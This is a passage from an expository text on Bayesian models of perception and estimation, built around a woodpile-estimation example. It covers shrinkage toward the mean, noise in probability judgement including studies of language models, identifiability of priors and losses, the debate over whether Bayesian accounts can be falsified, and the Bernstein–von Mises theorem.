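Multiplying this by −2σ² gives the ridge expression, with λ = σ²/σₛ². In the woodpile example, λ is 0.25 and the estimate from a single glance is 0.8x + 10. The same steps work for many coefficients, so ordinary ridge regression gives the posterior peak when every coefficient has a Gaussian prior centred on zero.

This equivalence is between answers, so it provides little evidence of how a system reaches them. A statistician may try several values of λ and keep whichever predicts new data best, without any opinion about logs. Since every quadratic penalty corresponds to some Gaussian prior, finding that prior is no evidence that the system holds it. The same caution applies to transformers, the networks behind most language models, which can make ridge-like predictions from examples in a prompt.

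Engineers often penalise a network's weights during training, which can also add shrinkage unrelated to the spread of the logs. Suppose a network with a single weight learns the slope from n logs, with readings and lengths measured from their means. Their covariance is 100 and the variance of the readings is 125, so with a penalty of λ the slope will be roughly 100n/(125n + λ). With λ = 250, the slope is 0.67 after 10 logs and 0.80 after 1,000. A slope that starts too low and rises with more training data therefore suggests a penalty on the weights. Handling more logs would not change the slope for a worker who already knows the woodpile, but four independent glances at the same log would raise it to 0.94.

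### Response scales, hedging and noisy axes

Sometimes the shrinkage comes from the way people give their answers. Suppose a worker with no prior reports raw impressions on a slider that runs from 30 to 70 cm, and must record any impression above 70 cm as 70. The noise in the impressions is 5 cm in good light and 10 cm at dusk. The average answer for a 70 cm log is then 68 cm in good light and 66 cm at dusk. A 60 cm log is hardly affected in good light, but its average answer at dusk is 59.2 cm. The answers shrink toward the middle, and shrink more when there is more noise, as Bayesian inference also predicts.

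A posterior-peak observer, like the one Jazayeri and Shadlen tested in the flash experiment, would give exactly these answers if it believed that every length from 30 to 70 cm was equally likely. An experimenter can separate the two explanations by extending the slider without changing the logs. If the slider caused the pull, the pull should disappear. A slider can't explain the results of the flash experiment, because people answered with a timed key press, which has no upper limit.

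People may also hedge by avoiding the ends of a scale. Suppose a worker using a slider from 0 to 100 cm mixes four parts impression with one part slider midpoint. This worker gives the same answers as the Bayesian worker, because the midpoint is also the mean length of the logs. If the slider runs to 160 cm, its midpoint is 80 cm, and the hedger's average answer for a 70 cm log rises from 66 to 72 cm, while the Bayesian's stays at 66 cm. Hedging may have contributed to the excessive shrinkage that Alexi and colleagues found in judgements of body size.

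Noise in the values on the horizontal axis can also lower the slope. Plotting the Bayesian worker's answers against the gauge's noisy readings instead of the true lengths would multiply the slope by another 0.8, lowering it to 0.64. This problem is less serious in most laboratory tasks, where the experimenter sets the stimulus and knows its value, than in studies of real-world risks, where the "true" value is often itself an estimate.

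In 1994 Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu showed that random error in probability judgements can make people look underconfident or overconfident, depending on how researchers group the judgements. When researchers group them by the objective probability of the event, the average judgement tends to be too close to the middle of the scale, so people look underconfident. When they group the same judgements by the probability people stated, events happen less often than stated at the high end and more often at the low end, so people look overconfident.

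A bounded scale can turn random error into shrinkage even if no answer ever reaches the ends. Suppose a judge knows that an event has a probability of 90%, but each answer is off by a random amount in log-odds, with a standard deviation of 1. The average answer is then about 87%. An upward error can raise the answer by at most 10 points, so errors of equal size in log-odds move it further down than up.

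### Noise in probability judgement

Fintan Costello and Paul Watts proposed a related explanation in 2014, called probability theory plus noise. In their model, people judge how probable an event is by recalling instances and counting how many of them include it. They count correctly, except that they misread each instance with probability d. If the true share is p, an instance counts as including the event with probability

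p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = (1 − 2d)p + d

With a misreading rate of d = 0.1, the average judgement is 0.8p + 0.1. It shrinks toward one half because misreadings create false instances of rare events and hide real instances of common ones.

*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) describes a rival model, the Bayesian Sampler, in which people never misread an instance. A person draws N instances, counts those that show the event, and combines the count with a prior. The prior is Beta(β, β), a symmetric curve that is bell-like or flat. Beta(1,1) is flat, so every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. With that prior and 8 instances, someone who counts k that show the event answers (k + 1)/10. Since k averages 8p, the average judgement is again 0.8p + 0.1.

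The two models differ in how much a person's answers vary when they judge the same event repeatedly. With N samples, the variance is q(1 − q)/N in the noise model, where q = 0.8p + 0.1, and N·p(1 − p)/(N + 2β)² in the Bayesian Sampler. The standard deviations below are for 8 samples in both models.

| True share p | Average judgement in both models | SD, Bayesian Sampler | SD, probability theory plus noise |
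|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.106 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.085 | 0.136 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.141 | 0.177 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.085 | 0.136 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.106 |

For an event that never happens, the Bayesian Sampler always counts zero instances and answers 0.1. In the noise model, the person sometimes misreads an instance, so the answer varies. Giving the noise model 12 or 13 samples would reduce its variability at p = 0.5 to the Sampler's, but its standard deviation at p = 0 would still be about 0.085.

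Rare events that people have learned about from experience would test this better than impossible events, because people who know that an event is impossible can answer 0 without recalling anything. Any unsteadiness in giving the answer would also add variance to the Sampler's predictions. A hump-shaped relation between average and variance wouldn't distinguish the two models, because both predict one. If m is the average judgement, the noise model gives a variance of m(1 − m)/8, and the Sampler gives the same curve lowered by 0.01125.

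Zhu and Griffiths looked for these patterns in four language models, GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of LLaMA-2. They asked for the probabilities of 24 pairs of events and their combinations. Half of the pairs were about the weather in England on a random day in 2025 and half about politics and society. They then combined the answers into sums that must be zero if the judgements obey probability theory, for example

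P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

If each estimate is 0.8p + 0.1, the true probabilities cancel, leaving 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.1. Sums with two more added terms than subtracted ones come to 0.2, and sums with equal numbers of each come to zero.

The language models' deviations followed this pattern, as people's do. The larger models deviated less, though none was fully coherent. Zhu and Griffiths also asked the models each question five times, sampling answers from the learned probabilities. As expected, answers varied more near the middle of the scale than near the ends.

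Zhu and Griffiths say these results do not distinguish the two explanations, but still favour the Bayesian Sampler because of how language models learn. Under certain assumptions, predicting the next word is mathematically equivalent to averaging over hidden causes, weighted by their posterior probabilities. One assumption is that the order of the observations doesn't matter, which they accept may not strictly hold for words. The equivalence also describes what a well-trained model should output, not what happens inside it. The sums are weak evidence too, because, as Zhu and Griffiths point out, someone who always answered 0.5 would produce a similar pattern of deviations. The variation between repeated answers rules out that explanation for the language models, but five repetitions are too few to measure the variance near 0 and 1 well.

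### Traces of recent trials

In some models, estimates shrink because the system has not fully let go of what it met before. Thurley (2016), in *Magnitude Estimation with Noisy Integrators Linked by an Adaptive Reference*, models someone who reproduces durations by aiming for a reference value, which changes on every trial:

new reference = a × current measurement + (1 − a) × previous reference

Over many trials, the average reproduction of a stimulus s is a·s + (1 − a) × the mean of the stimuli, so the regression slope is a. The system stores one number and does no calculation with probabilities. If it adjusts a to minimise its error, it will also shrink more when the noise is large relative to the spread of the stimuli. The best value of a is about 0.88 in the woodpile and about 0.59 at dusk, while the Bayesian worker's slopes are 0.8 and 0.5. The system with the running reference should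 shrink less than the Bayesian worker because the reference is itself noisy. Its lowest possible error in the woodpile is 22.2, compared with 20 for the Bayesian worker and 25 for the raw impressions.

If estimates shrink toward a running reference, the previous stimulus affects the current answer with a weight of a(1 − a), whereas a fixed prior predicts no such effect when the stimuli come in random order. The duration data in *Individual beliefs about temporal continuity explain variation of perceptual biases* fall between these predictions. Across 14 people, the previous stimulus had an average weight of 0.107, while a running reference with the same shrinkage would have produced about 0.22. The results for distances and angles were similar. A model with a slowly drifting prior mean, which includes both alternatives as special cases, predicted new trials best for eight of the 14 people,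 and a fixed prior was sufficient for the other six.

However, the running reference could also result from Bayesian inference. A Bayesian who believes that each stimulus equals the last one plus a random change follows the same equation once the weights have settled. That belief is the wrong prior for an experiment with shuffled stimuli, but someone who holds it may still be applying Bayes' rule.

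Boboeva, Pezzotta and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying network model links recency and central tendency biases in working memory*, propose a mechanism that stores no average. In their task, people or rats hear two sounds a few seconds apart and choose the louder one. The model's memory module holds the first sound as a localised bump of activity. A slower module, representing the posterior parietal cortex, often still has its bump at the position of a sound from an earlier trial. Its signals sometimes move the memory module's bump to that position.

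A simplified version of the model needs only one number, the probability ε that an old stimulus replaces the current one in memory. If a worker remembered logs this way with ε = 0.2 and no other noise, the average remembered length would be

0.8 × true length + 0.2 × 50

which is the Bayesian worker's line again, although no individual memory moves toward the mean. For a 70 cm log, four out of five memories would be correct and the rest would be scattered across the woodpile. The Bayesian worker's answers form a single cluster around 66 cm. Separate clusters would not settle the matter, since a person who switches between prior and evidence from trial to trial could produce them too. Changing the spread of the logs would be a further test. Halving it lowers the Bayesian slope from 0.8 to 0.5, but with a fixed ε the slope stays at 0.8.

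The model draws on an earlier experiment in which silencing the posterior parietal cortex of rats reduced both the pull toward the mean and the influence of recent trials. Weakening the connection between the model's two modules has the same effect. Boboeva and colleagues then tested the model's predictions on 34 people, using loudness distributions that were either skewed or had two peaks. With two peaks, a Bayesian with the right prior should do well on some comparisons that the replacement model predicts will be hard. The replacement model fitted people's accuracy better, with ε at about 0.55. The Bayesian model in this comparison had a fixed prior and no uncertainty about the second sound, so the result counts against that version but not every Bayesian account.

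Timing provides other ways to tell the explanations apart. In the network, a longer delay between the two sounds gives the old trace more time to replace the current one, and people's bias also grew with the delay. Olkkonen and colleagues found more shrinkage after a delay, which seemed to result from noisier evidence but could also result from replacement. Adding noise to the stimulus is therefore a cleaner test of Bayesian weighting than lengthening the delay. A longer pause between trials should reduce the bias in the network, because old traces fade, but there is no reason for the pause to matter if the prior is fixed. People were less biased after pauses of more than three seconds. However, they chose when to start each trial, so trials after long pauses may have differed in other ways, such as how rested people were.

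Recent trials can also make a system appear to have learned the long-run mean when it has not. Boboeva and colleagues fitted a regression to their network's choices, using the last four trials and the mean of all past stimuli as predictors, and the mean received a large weight. This weight became much smaller when they included ten past trials. Checking only for an influence of the last trial would miss some of these networks. Without adaptation (the gradual tiring of active cells), the slow module no longer produced detectable effects of recent trials, but the pull toward the mean remained.

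Boboeva and colleagues suggest that replacing a memory with a past stimulus could be how the brain approximates Bayesian inference, using single samples from the prior instead of the whole distribution. Kilpatrick (2018), in *Synaptic mechanisms of interference in working memory*, connects a similar network to Bayesian inference more directly. In this network, recently active connections briefly strengthen, which biases the memory of a target's location toward the previous target. Kilpatrick links this to a probabilistic model that predicts each target from earlier ones. The same effect that causes errors when targets are shuffled helps the network remember repeating targets better than a network with fixed connections does.

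## Can a system's prior be recovered from its behaviour?

Suppose a researcher already knows that the firewood worker is Bayesian and wants to find out what the worker expects. In good light, the average answers have a regression slope of 0.8 and cross the diagonal at 50 cm, so the prior mean must be 50 cm. The width of the prior is harder to determine, because the slope depends only on the ratio of the prior variance to the noise variance. A prior standard deviation of 20 cm with noise of 10 cm gives 400/500, the same 0.8 as the original 10 cm and 5 cm.

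The scatter of the answers can help distinguish the two priors. Repeated answers to the same log have a standard deviation equal to the slope times the noise, which is 4 cm for the worker with the narrow prior and 8 cm for the one with the wide prior. But people also add some error when they report an estimate, and a reporting error of 6.9 cm would raise the first worker's scatter to 8 cm too. Workers can also be wrong about their own noise. If a worker with the wide prior has a noise of 5 cm but believes it is 10 cm, their answers will have the same average and scatter as those of the worker with the narrow prior.

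In *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*, Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024) found this trade-off in simulated responses to a task where people reproduce a magnitude, for example by throwing something a given distance. They trained a neural network to output the best action for any combination of prior, noise and cost function, so they could quickly search for combinations that fit a set of responses. The fit depended only on the ratio of prior uncertainty to sensory uncertainty. When they fixed either one at its true value, they could recover the other much more accurately. In a real experiment, a researcher could fix the sensory uncertainty by measuring it in a separate task.

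### Trading the prior against the loss

The loss function adds another ambiguity. For an impression x, a Bayesian reports the ŝ that minimises

∫ likelihood(x | s) · prior(s) · loss(s, ŝ) ds

Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, point out that a Bayesian observer's responses depend only on the product of its prior, likelihood and loss function. If we multiply each of these by a function of the stimulus s, and the three functions multiply to a constant, every response stays the same.

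For example, we can move the whole bell curve out of the worker's prior and into the loss. The new worker thinks all lengths equally likely but cares more about errors on logs near 50 cm, so we multiply the squared error by exp[−(s − 50)²/200]. An error on a 70 cm log then counts only 0.135 times as much as the same error on a 50 cm log. With an impression of 70 cm, this worker still answers 66 cm.

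Researchers have to restrict what the prior, likelihood and loss can be. They can assume that the likelihood comes from a particular kind of noise, or pay people according to a known loss and assume that they adopt it. They can also measure one of the three in a separate task or condition. Acerbi and colleagues wanted to find out which of these precautions work before running an experiment.

Their method starts with a reference observer, a simulated Bayesian with plausible values for its prior, noise, loss and reporting error. It then asks how well data from this observer would support a rival with different values. If Dᵢ measures how much their response distributions differ for stimulus i (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and Pᵢ is how often stimulus i appears, then over N trials

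average log support for the rival, relative to the reference ≈ −N · Σ Pᵢ·Dᵢ

Suppose two workers' answers each scatter by 4 cm, but their average answers for every log differ by 0.4 cm. D is 0.4²/(2 × 4²) = 0.005. The data would typically favour the true worker by a factor of only about 1.6 after 100 trials and about 150 after 1,000. Acerbi and colleagues drew many rivals in proportion to their expected support and compared the rivals' priors with the reference prior. If the priors varied widely, the experiment could not recover the prior with that number of trials.

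They first simulated an experiment much like Jazayeri and Shadlen's, with 500 trials in each of the short and long ranges. Fitting the simulated data recovered the mean of the prior reasonably well but made the prior considerably too narrow, because the fit did not cleanly separate sensory noise from motor noise in the key press. Running 1,000 trials in a single range improved the recovery only slightly. Measuring the motor noise separately helped far more, and this design had a 79% probability of being the most accurate of the four they compared.

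The remaining design encouraged the observer to report something closer to the peak of the posterior. Controlling the loss this way made the recovered prior considerably worse. The simulated data provided little information about the width of the loss function in any case. Acerbi and colleagues therefore suggest independently checking any claim about which loss people use in timing, including Jazayeri and Shadlen's. The posterior-mean observer's success in the flash experiment depended partly on assuming a particular prior.

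The other simulation, which concerned the speed of moving objects, gave better results. Earlier work had inferred that people expect slow movement. The simulated observer judged speeds at high and low contrast, with the same prior throughout but twice as much noise at low contrast. The method recovered the prior's shape quite accurately, even when it allowed the observer's beliefs about noise to differ from the actual noise. The two noise levels may partly explain the better results.

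### What several noise levels add

*Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Cognition* (2025) gives more reason than most earlier work to expect that all three parts can be recovered, provided that researchers collect data at several noise levels. Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026) present theorems that support this in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*. In their model, a system encodes a one-dimensional quantity on an internal scale with Gaussian noise, applies Bayes' rule and minimises a loss of the form |error|ᵖ. The loss is squared error when p = 2 and absolute error when p = 1. As p approaches 0, the system reports the peak of the posterior.

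The precision of the encoding is the easiest part to recover. Suppose the worker has no reporting error and judges logs of 50 and 51 cm many times. The answer for the longer log will be the higher one in about 55.6% of pairs. A longer impression always produces a longer answer, so this percentage depends only on the impressions, whatever the prior or loss. If J is the Fisher information, then

√J = √(4π) × rate at which this probability rises with the difference in length

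In the example, this is about 3.54 × 0.056, or 0.2 per cm. Its inverse is the noise of 5 cm.

If the researcher also knows the loss, the bias reveals the prior. The formula for average bias given earlier contains only J, which is now known, and the slope of the log prior at each value. But if the loss is unknown and there is only one level of noise, many combinations produce the same bias. An observer with exponent p₁ and one with exponent p₂ are indistinguishable when the noise is small and

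prior₂ ∝ prior₁ · J^((p₂ − p₁)/4)

For an observer who reports the posterior peak, p in this formula is −1 instead of 0. Suppose J is four times as high for vertical lines as for oblique ones, and the observer has a flat prior and squared-error loss. A researcher who assumed p = 8 would conclude that the observer considers vertical lines eight times as likely as oblique ones. A researcher who assumed that the observer reports the posterior peak would conclude that the observer considers them about a third as likely. When Hahn and colleagues simulated an observer of this kind for 10,000 trials, models with different losses and priors fitted equally well. If J is the same everywhere, as in the woodpile, the researcher will infer the same prior whichever of these losses they assume.

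With two levels of noise, Hahn and colleagues prove that the encoding, prior and loss are nearly always identifiable together. The researcher doesn't need to know how large the noise is at either level, only that the levels differ. The proof assumes that

- the noise is small at both levels,
- the prior and the encoding are smooth, and the same at both levels,
- the loss belongs to the |error|ᵖ family, with p from a finite list such as 0, 1, 2, 4 and 6, and
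- the researcher knows the full distribution of responses to every stimulus, which in practice means having a great many trials.

Changing the noise helps to tell rival models apart. In the small-noise formula, both the prior term and the encoding term grow in proportion to the noise variance, so doubling the noise would not reduce the ambiguity. The improvement must come from smaller effects that the formula leaves out. This may be why, in the simulations, pairing a high noise level with a low one worked particularly well. Too much noise obscures the details of the prior, while too little leaves hardly any bias from which to infer it. With a single level, even 40,000 trials did not always identify the loss. Going from one noise level to four may help more than doubling the number of trials.

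Symmetric reporting error doesn't undermine the theorem, and the woodpile shows how extra noise levels can separate it from the rest. If τ is the standard deviation of the reporting error and w the slope, then

variance of answers to one log = σₛ²·w(1 − w) + τ²

Doubling the sensory noise at dusk therefore separates the two workers whose answers matched in good light:

| Prior SD (cm) | Noise in good light (cm) | Reporting error (cm) | Slope, good light | SD of answers, good light | Slope, dusk | SD of answers, dusk |
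|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 6.9 | 0.8 | 8 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.8 | 8 | 0.5 | 10 |

The variance rises by 9 for the worker with the narrow prior and by 36 for the one with the wide prior. Dividing each rise by 0.09, the change in w(1 − w), gives prior variances of 100 and 400. This calculation works only if the workers know how noisy their glances are.

Hahn and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by de Gardelle and colleagues, in which people saw tilted patterns for between 20 and 1,000 ms and reproduced the tilt. The precision they inferred was highest for vertical and horizontal patterns, and it agreed with thresholds from a separate discrimination task. With 2,000 trials, the log-likelihoods of the best and worst loss functions generally differed by less than 5 when all the trials had the same exposure time, but could differ by more than 20 when the trials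 came from two very different exposure times.

The pooled data from roughly 10,000 trials favoured a high exponent, such as p = 8, over the usual squared error. They also suggested a nearly flat prior, which matched the tilts in the experiment, whereas the encoding matched the orientations common in everyday scenes. Wei and Stocker's account ties the encoding to the prior, but here the two seem to have followed different statistics. Hahn and colleagues suggest that the encoding and the prior may adapt at different speeds.

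### A case that extra noise levels don't fix

The exceptions to the theorem are rare in a mathematical sense, but they include a popular model of timing and other magnitudes. In this model, noise grows in proportion to the magnitude and the prior is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the magnitude follows a bell curve. Let that curve have mean μ and standard deviation σ₀, and let m be the noisy impression on the logarithmic scale. The posterior on that scale is a bell curve with mean wm + (1 − w)μ and variance (1 − w)σ₀². Converting back to the original scale gives

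log of estimate = wm + (1 − w)(μ + c·σ₀²)

where c is ½ for the posterior mean, 0 for the median and −1 for the peak. Changing the loss therefore has exactly the same effect as moving the centre of the prior, whatever the noise.

When σ₀ = 0.2, three observers give the same answers: one who reports the posterior median with a prior centred on 700 ms, one who reports the posterior mean with a prior centred on 686 ms, and one who reports the posterior peak with a prior centred on 729 ms. Testing more noise levels will not distinguish them, though this may not matter to a researcher who only wants to know roughly where the prior lies.

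Different losses fit Remington and colleagues' data on human timing almost equally well. Hahn and colleagues then simulated the same kind of observer at four noise levels and still could not identify the loss. They could identify it when the simulated observer had adapted to intervals with two common values instead of one, because its prior was no longer lognormal. They leave this prediction for experimenters to test.

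Straub and colleagues found that using two noise levels does help with a different ambiguity in the lognormal model. People may throw short because they expect near targets or because long throws take effort. In one version of the model, effort shortens every planned throw by 10%, however noisy the person's view of the target, whereas the pull of the prior gets stronger with noise. In simulations, 45 trials at each of two noise levels distinguished these explanations better than 90 trials at either level alone.

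They also fitted real data. For one person, who threw beanbags at targets averaging 2.15 m away, the inferred prior means were close to that average. For another, who reproduced forces, the inferred prior mean varied greatly with the cost function. Reporting only one of these fits would give a misleading impression of how much can be learned from the data.

### Why a suitable prior nearly always exists

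So far we have assumed that the system is Bayesian. Without that assumption, we face a different problem, because a Bayesian model may fit a system that isn't Bayesian in any interesting sense. The complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s, explains why this happens so easily.

A rule for turning evidence into answers is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Wald showed that, under certain conditions, every admissible rule is the Bayesian rule for some prior.

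Suppose logs come in only two lengths, 40 and 60 cm. Any rule has one average error for the short logs and one for the long logs, so we can plot it as a point. If workers may also choose between rules at random, the achievable points fill a region with no dents in its edge. An admissible rule lies on the lower-left edge, where reducing one error means increasing the other. We can draw a straight line that touches the region at that point without cutting into it. The tilt of the line gives a weight for each length, and the rule minimises the weighted sum of the two errors. These weights form a prior when they are scaled to add up to 1.

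The argument works for any finite number of states. With infinitely many, the theorem needs further conditions, for example that the states lie within a closed, bounded range and that the average errors vary continuously across it. Without such conditions, some admissible rules are only limits of Bayesian ones. If a log could have any length, for instance, reporting the raw impression of its length is such a rule, because the matching prior would have to be infinitely wide.

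The theorem does exclude some rules. A worker who always answers 1.1x − 5 exaggerates the differences between logs and has an expected squared error of at least 30.25 for every length. Answering with the raw impression x gives an expected squared error of 25 for every length, so the worker's rule is inadmissible. But any rule that answers ax + (1 − a)·50, with a between 0 and 1, is Bayesian for a Gaussian prior with variance 25a/(1 − a). The prior's standard deviation is 5 cm for a slope of 0.5 and about 22 cm for a slope of 0.95, regardless of the logs' actual lengths.

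Saying that a system behaves as if it were Bayesian with some prior therefore means little more than that it doesn't waste accuracy, and it means even that much only if the researcher holds the noise and the loss fixed. If the researcher can choose the loss as well, the worker who exaggerates is also Bayesian, with a flat prior and a penalty that is lowest when the answer equals 1.1s − 5.

### The dispute over falsifiability

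Psychologists have argued about whether this flexibility makes Bayesian explanations empty. In 2011 Matt Jones and Bradley Love argued that models that derive behaviour from rational principles alone are unconstrained by evidence about mental processes, and that researchers seldom measure the environments the models assume. Bowers and Davis, in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), went further and called the models unfalsifiable, because researchers can adjust the prior, likelihood or loss after seeing the results.

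Bowers and Davis used the expectation of slow movement as one of their examples. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson proposed this prior in 2002 to explain why objects seem slower at low contrast, but acknowledged that they had no direct evidence for it. Other researchers later found that fast objects often seem faster at low contrast. Stocker and Simoncelli replied that their own Bayesian model could fit such a result with a prior that rises again at high speeds. Bowers and Davis objected that this change had no justification other than fitting the data.

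The loss function can be just as flexible. Football goalkeepers usually dive before a penalty kick, although they would save more shots if they waited. One explanation is that they are also minimising regret, since conceding a goal feels worse after standing still. As Bowers and Davis note, if goalkeepers had waited, researchers could have called that optimal too.

Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, replied that critics should distinguish a model from a framework. A model of one task, with a stated prior and loss, makes predictions that can fail. A framework is a set of tools for building models, and scientists judge it by whether those models keep making successful new predictions or keep needing repairs. They argued that the same is true of the theory of evolution, and that neural network models of the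 mind have at least as many adjustable parts as Bayesian models, whose assumptions are just more explicit. Researchers can also fix a prior in advance, as Griffiths and Tenenbaum did in 2006 when they measured the distributions of everyday quantities and derived their predictions from them.

Griffiths and colleagues also said that Bayesian models usually describe the problem people are solving, without claiming that people multiply priors by likelihoods. Someone can come close to the Bayesian answer just by comparing a new case with remembered examples. Bowers and Davis responded that, in practice, researchers treat a model's success as evidence that people are optimal as well.

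The reply works for models whose priors come from outside the data they explain. It works much less well when researchers infer the prior from the same responses that the model is supposed to explain. The reply also includes the concession that matters most for inferring a mechanism from behaviour, which is that a match with the Bayesian answer doesn't show how a system arrived at it.

### Recovering a prior that nobody holds

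Good recovery in simulations doesn't answer Bowers and Davis either. Acerbi and colleagues showed that an experiment could recover a slow-speed prior from an observer who has one. They didn't test whether people are such observers, because every simulated observer was Bayesian (apart from occasional lapses). Hahn and colleagues also assume a Bayesian observer, and say that some datasets may not satisfy this assumption. They recommend simulating responses from the fitted model and checking that the simulated responses reproduce the biases and variability in the data.

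That check can still fail to detect that a system has no prior. The child who has learned to "take four-fifths and add ten" is an example. If a researcher knows that the noise is 5 cm and fits a Bayesian model to the child's answers in good light, the model will fit perfectly and give a prior with a mean of 50 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm.

Changing the light can reveal the mismatch. At dusk, the child's slope stays at 0.8 while the scatter of the answers doubles from 4 to 8 cm. A Bayesian with a fixed prior, an accurate estimate of its own noise and a constant reporting error can't produce this combination, because its slope would fall. But a Bayesian who hadn't noticed the dimmer light would answer exactly as the child does. And trained networks like Orhan and Ma's, which adjust to how reliable their inputs are, could pass the test without applying Bayes' rule to each log.

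## Why does the test fail when a system is highly accurate?

In bright light, as in dim light, we can tell the child with the fixed rule from a Bayesian, because the child keeps calling a 70 cm log 66 cm while the Bayesian's answers move toward 70. But as the light gets brighter, the Bayesian becomes harder to tell from someone who follows an even simpler rule and reports the raw impression.

The prior weight is

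1 − w = σ² / (σₛ² + σ²)

so it goes to zero as the noise does. Once the noise is small, cutting it to a tenth cuts the pull toward the prior to about a hundredth. In the woodpile, where the prior has a mean of 50 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, the figures are:

| Noise SD (cm) | Prior weight | Average estimate of a 70 cm log (cm) | Drop in that estimate if the prior mean were 40 cm | Trials needed to detect shrinkage |
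|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 66 | 2 cm | 16 |
| 1 | 0.0099 | 69.8 | 0.1 cm | 400 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 69.998 | 0.001 cm | 40,000 |
| 0 | 0 | 70 | none | no number is enough |

With a noise of 0.1 cm, the Bayesian's average answer for the 70 cm log is 69.998 cm. A linear rule that repeats the impression averages 70 cm, and so does a lookup table that lists a length for every impression, so all three are right for practical purposes.

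Training also rewards a system very little for learning the prior when its evidence is this precise. Using the prior lowers the mean squared error from 25 to 20 square centimetres when the noise is 5 cm, and from 1 to 0.99 when it is 1 cm. At 0.1 cm, the reduction is about a millionth of a square centimetre. A network trained only on such precise readings could ignore the prior with almost no increase in error.

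### How many trials it would take

The last column of the table assumes that the experimenter draws logs at random from the woodpile, fits a line to the answers, and asks whether its slope is below 1. The standard error of the slope is roughly the scatter of the answers around the line, divided by the spread of the true lengths and by √n, where n is the number of trials. If measurement noise is the only source of scatter, the answers scatter by wσ. Shrinkage equals two standard errors when

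1 − w = 2wσ / (σₛ√n)

Substituting for w, both sides have the same denominator, σₛ² + σ², which cancels. That leaves √n = 2σₛ/σ, and so

n = 4 × prior variance / noise variance

This gives 4 × 100/25 = 16 trials for a noise of 5 cm, 400 for 1 cm and 40,000 for 0.1 cm. With that many trials, the measured shrinkage will exceed two standard errors only about half the time, and raising that to 80% takes roughly twice as many. Random error in reporting the answers raises the number much further. If the worker's noise is 0.1 cm but the reporting error is 1 cm, the test needs about four million trials.

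Small systematic errors are worse, because more trials don't average them out. Suppose the logs come in whole centimetres and the worker answers in whole centimetres. The pull on the 70 cm log is 0.002 cm, and an estimate would have to fall below 69.5 before the answer changed, which at this noise level practically never happens. The slope is then 1 however long the experiment runs. (If the lengths vary continuously, the rounding errors do mostly average out, but the experimenter needs about nine times as many trials.)

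A gain error, which multiplies every answer by the same factor, can either hide shrinkage or imitate it. If the worker with 0.1 cm of noise gives answers that are 1% too long, the slope is 1.0099. If the answers are 1% too short, the slope is 0.9899, which looks like a prior weight of 0.01, about a hundred times the real one. Running millions of trials would give a more precise slope but wouldn't show how much of it came from the gain and how much from the prior. The point where the line crosses the diagonal helps somewhat, since a pure gain error puts it at 0 cm and a prior puts it at 50 cm. But when answers are 1% too short, adding a constant error of 0.5 cm to every answer also moves the crossing to 50 cm.

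### When the input states the answer

Now suppose that each log carries a label with its exact length, and that the worker knows the labels are always right. The likelihood is zero for every length except the one on the label, so multiplying it by any prior that allows that length puts all the probability there. Priors centred on 40 cm and 50 cm then produce identical answers, and neither more trials nor a finer response scale can help tell them apart. With a noise of 0.1 cm, those two priors still produced answers 0.001 cm apart, which a good enough experiment could in principle detect.

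Many tasks for language models come close to this, because a text prompt can contain everything needed to work out the answer. In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) point out that a perfect predictor is indistinguishable from a linear model. In one of their tasks, GPT-5 Mini's estimates from text were nearly perfect.

A prior can still affect an estimate based on exact information if that information is ambiguous. Suppose the label gives only the difference between the log's length and 50 cm, which is 20 cm. The log could be 30 or 70 cm long. If the worker's prior has a mean of 55 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, 70 cm is about seven times as probable as 30 cm. The posterior mean is 65.2 cm, even though there is no noise. An experimenter who wants to study the prior of a very accurate system could therefore make the input ambiguous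 instead of noisy.

### Plentiful data has the same effect

Averaging 25 independent glances at a log, each with a noise of 5 cm, reduces the noise to 1 cm, and averaging 2,500 reduces it to 0.1 cm. The table therefore also describes a worker with ordinary eyesight who averages many glances.

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem extends this result far beyond the woodpile example. *On the Bernstein-Von Mises Theorem for High Dimensional Nonlinear Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Lu, 2017) describes how the posterior approaches a bell curve as the sample grows without limit or the noise falls to zero. In the standard version for large samples, the curve is centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate and has a variance of 1/(nI), where n is the number of observations and I is the Fisher information in each. Neither the centre nor the variance depends on the prior. For the woodpile, I = 0.04, so the variance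 after 25 glances is 1.

Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, sets out the classical conditions. In outline, they require that

- the model of the data is correct and has a fixed number of unknowns,
- the data can single out the true value, which doesn't lie on the edge of the allowed range,
- the likelihood is smooth enough, with positive Fisher information, and
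- the prior density is continuous, and not zero, around the true value.

If the prior rules out the true value, no amount of data removes the prior's influence. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) proves a version of the theorem that covers this case. The posterior concentrates around the allowed value whose predictions are closest to the actual data. A worker who is certain that no log exceeds 60 cm will therefore estimate a 70 cm log at 60 cm, even in perfect light. So a very accurate system can still reveal the firm limits in its prior.

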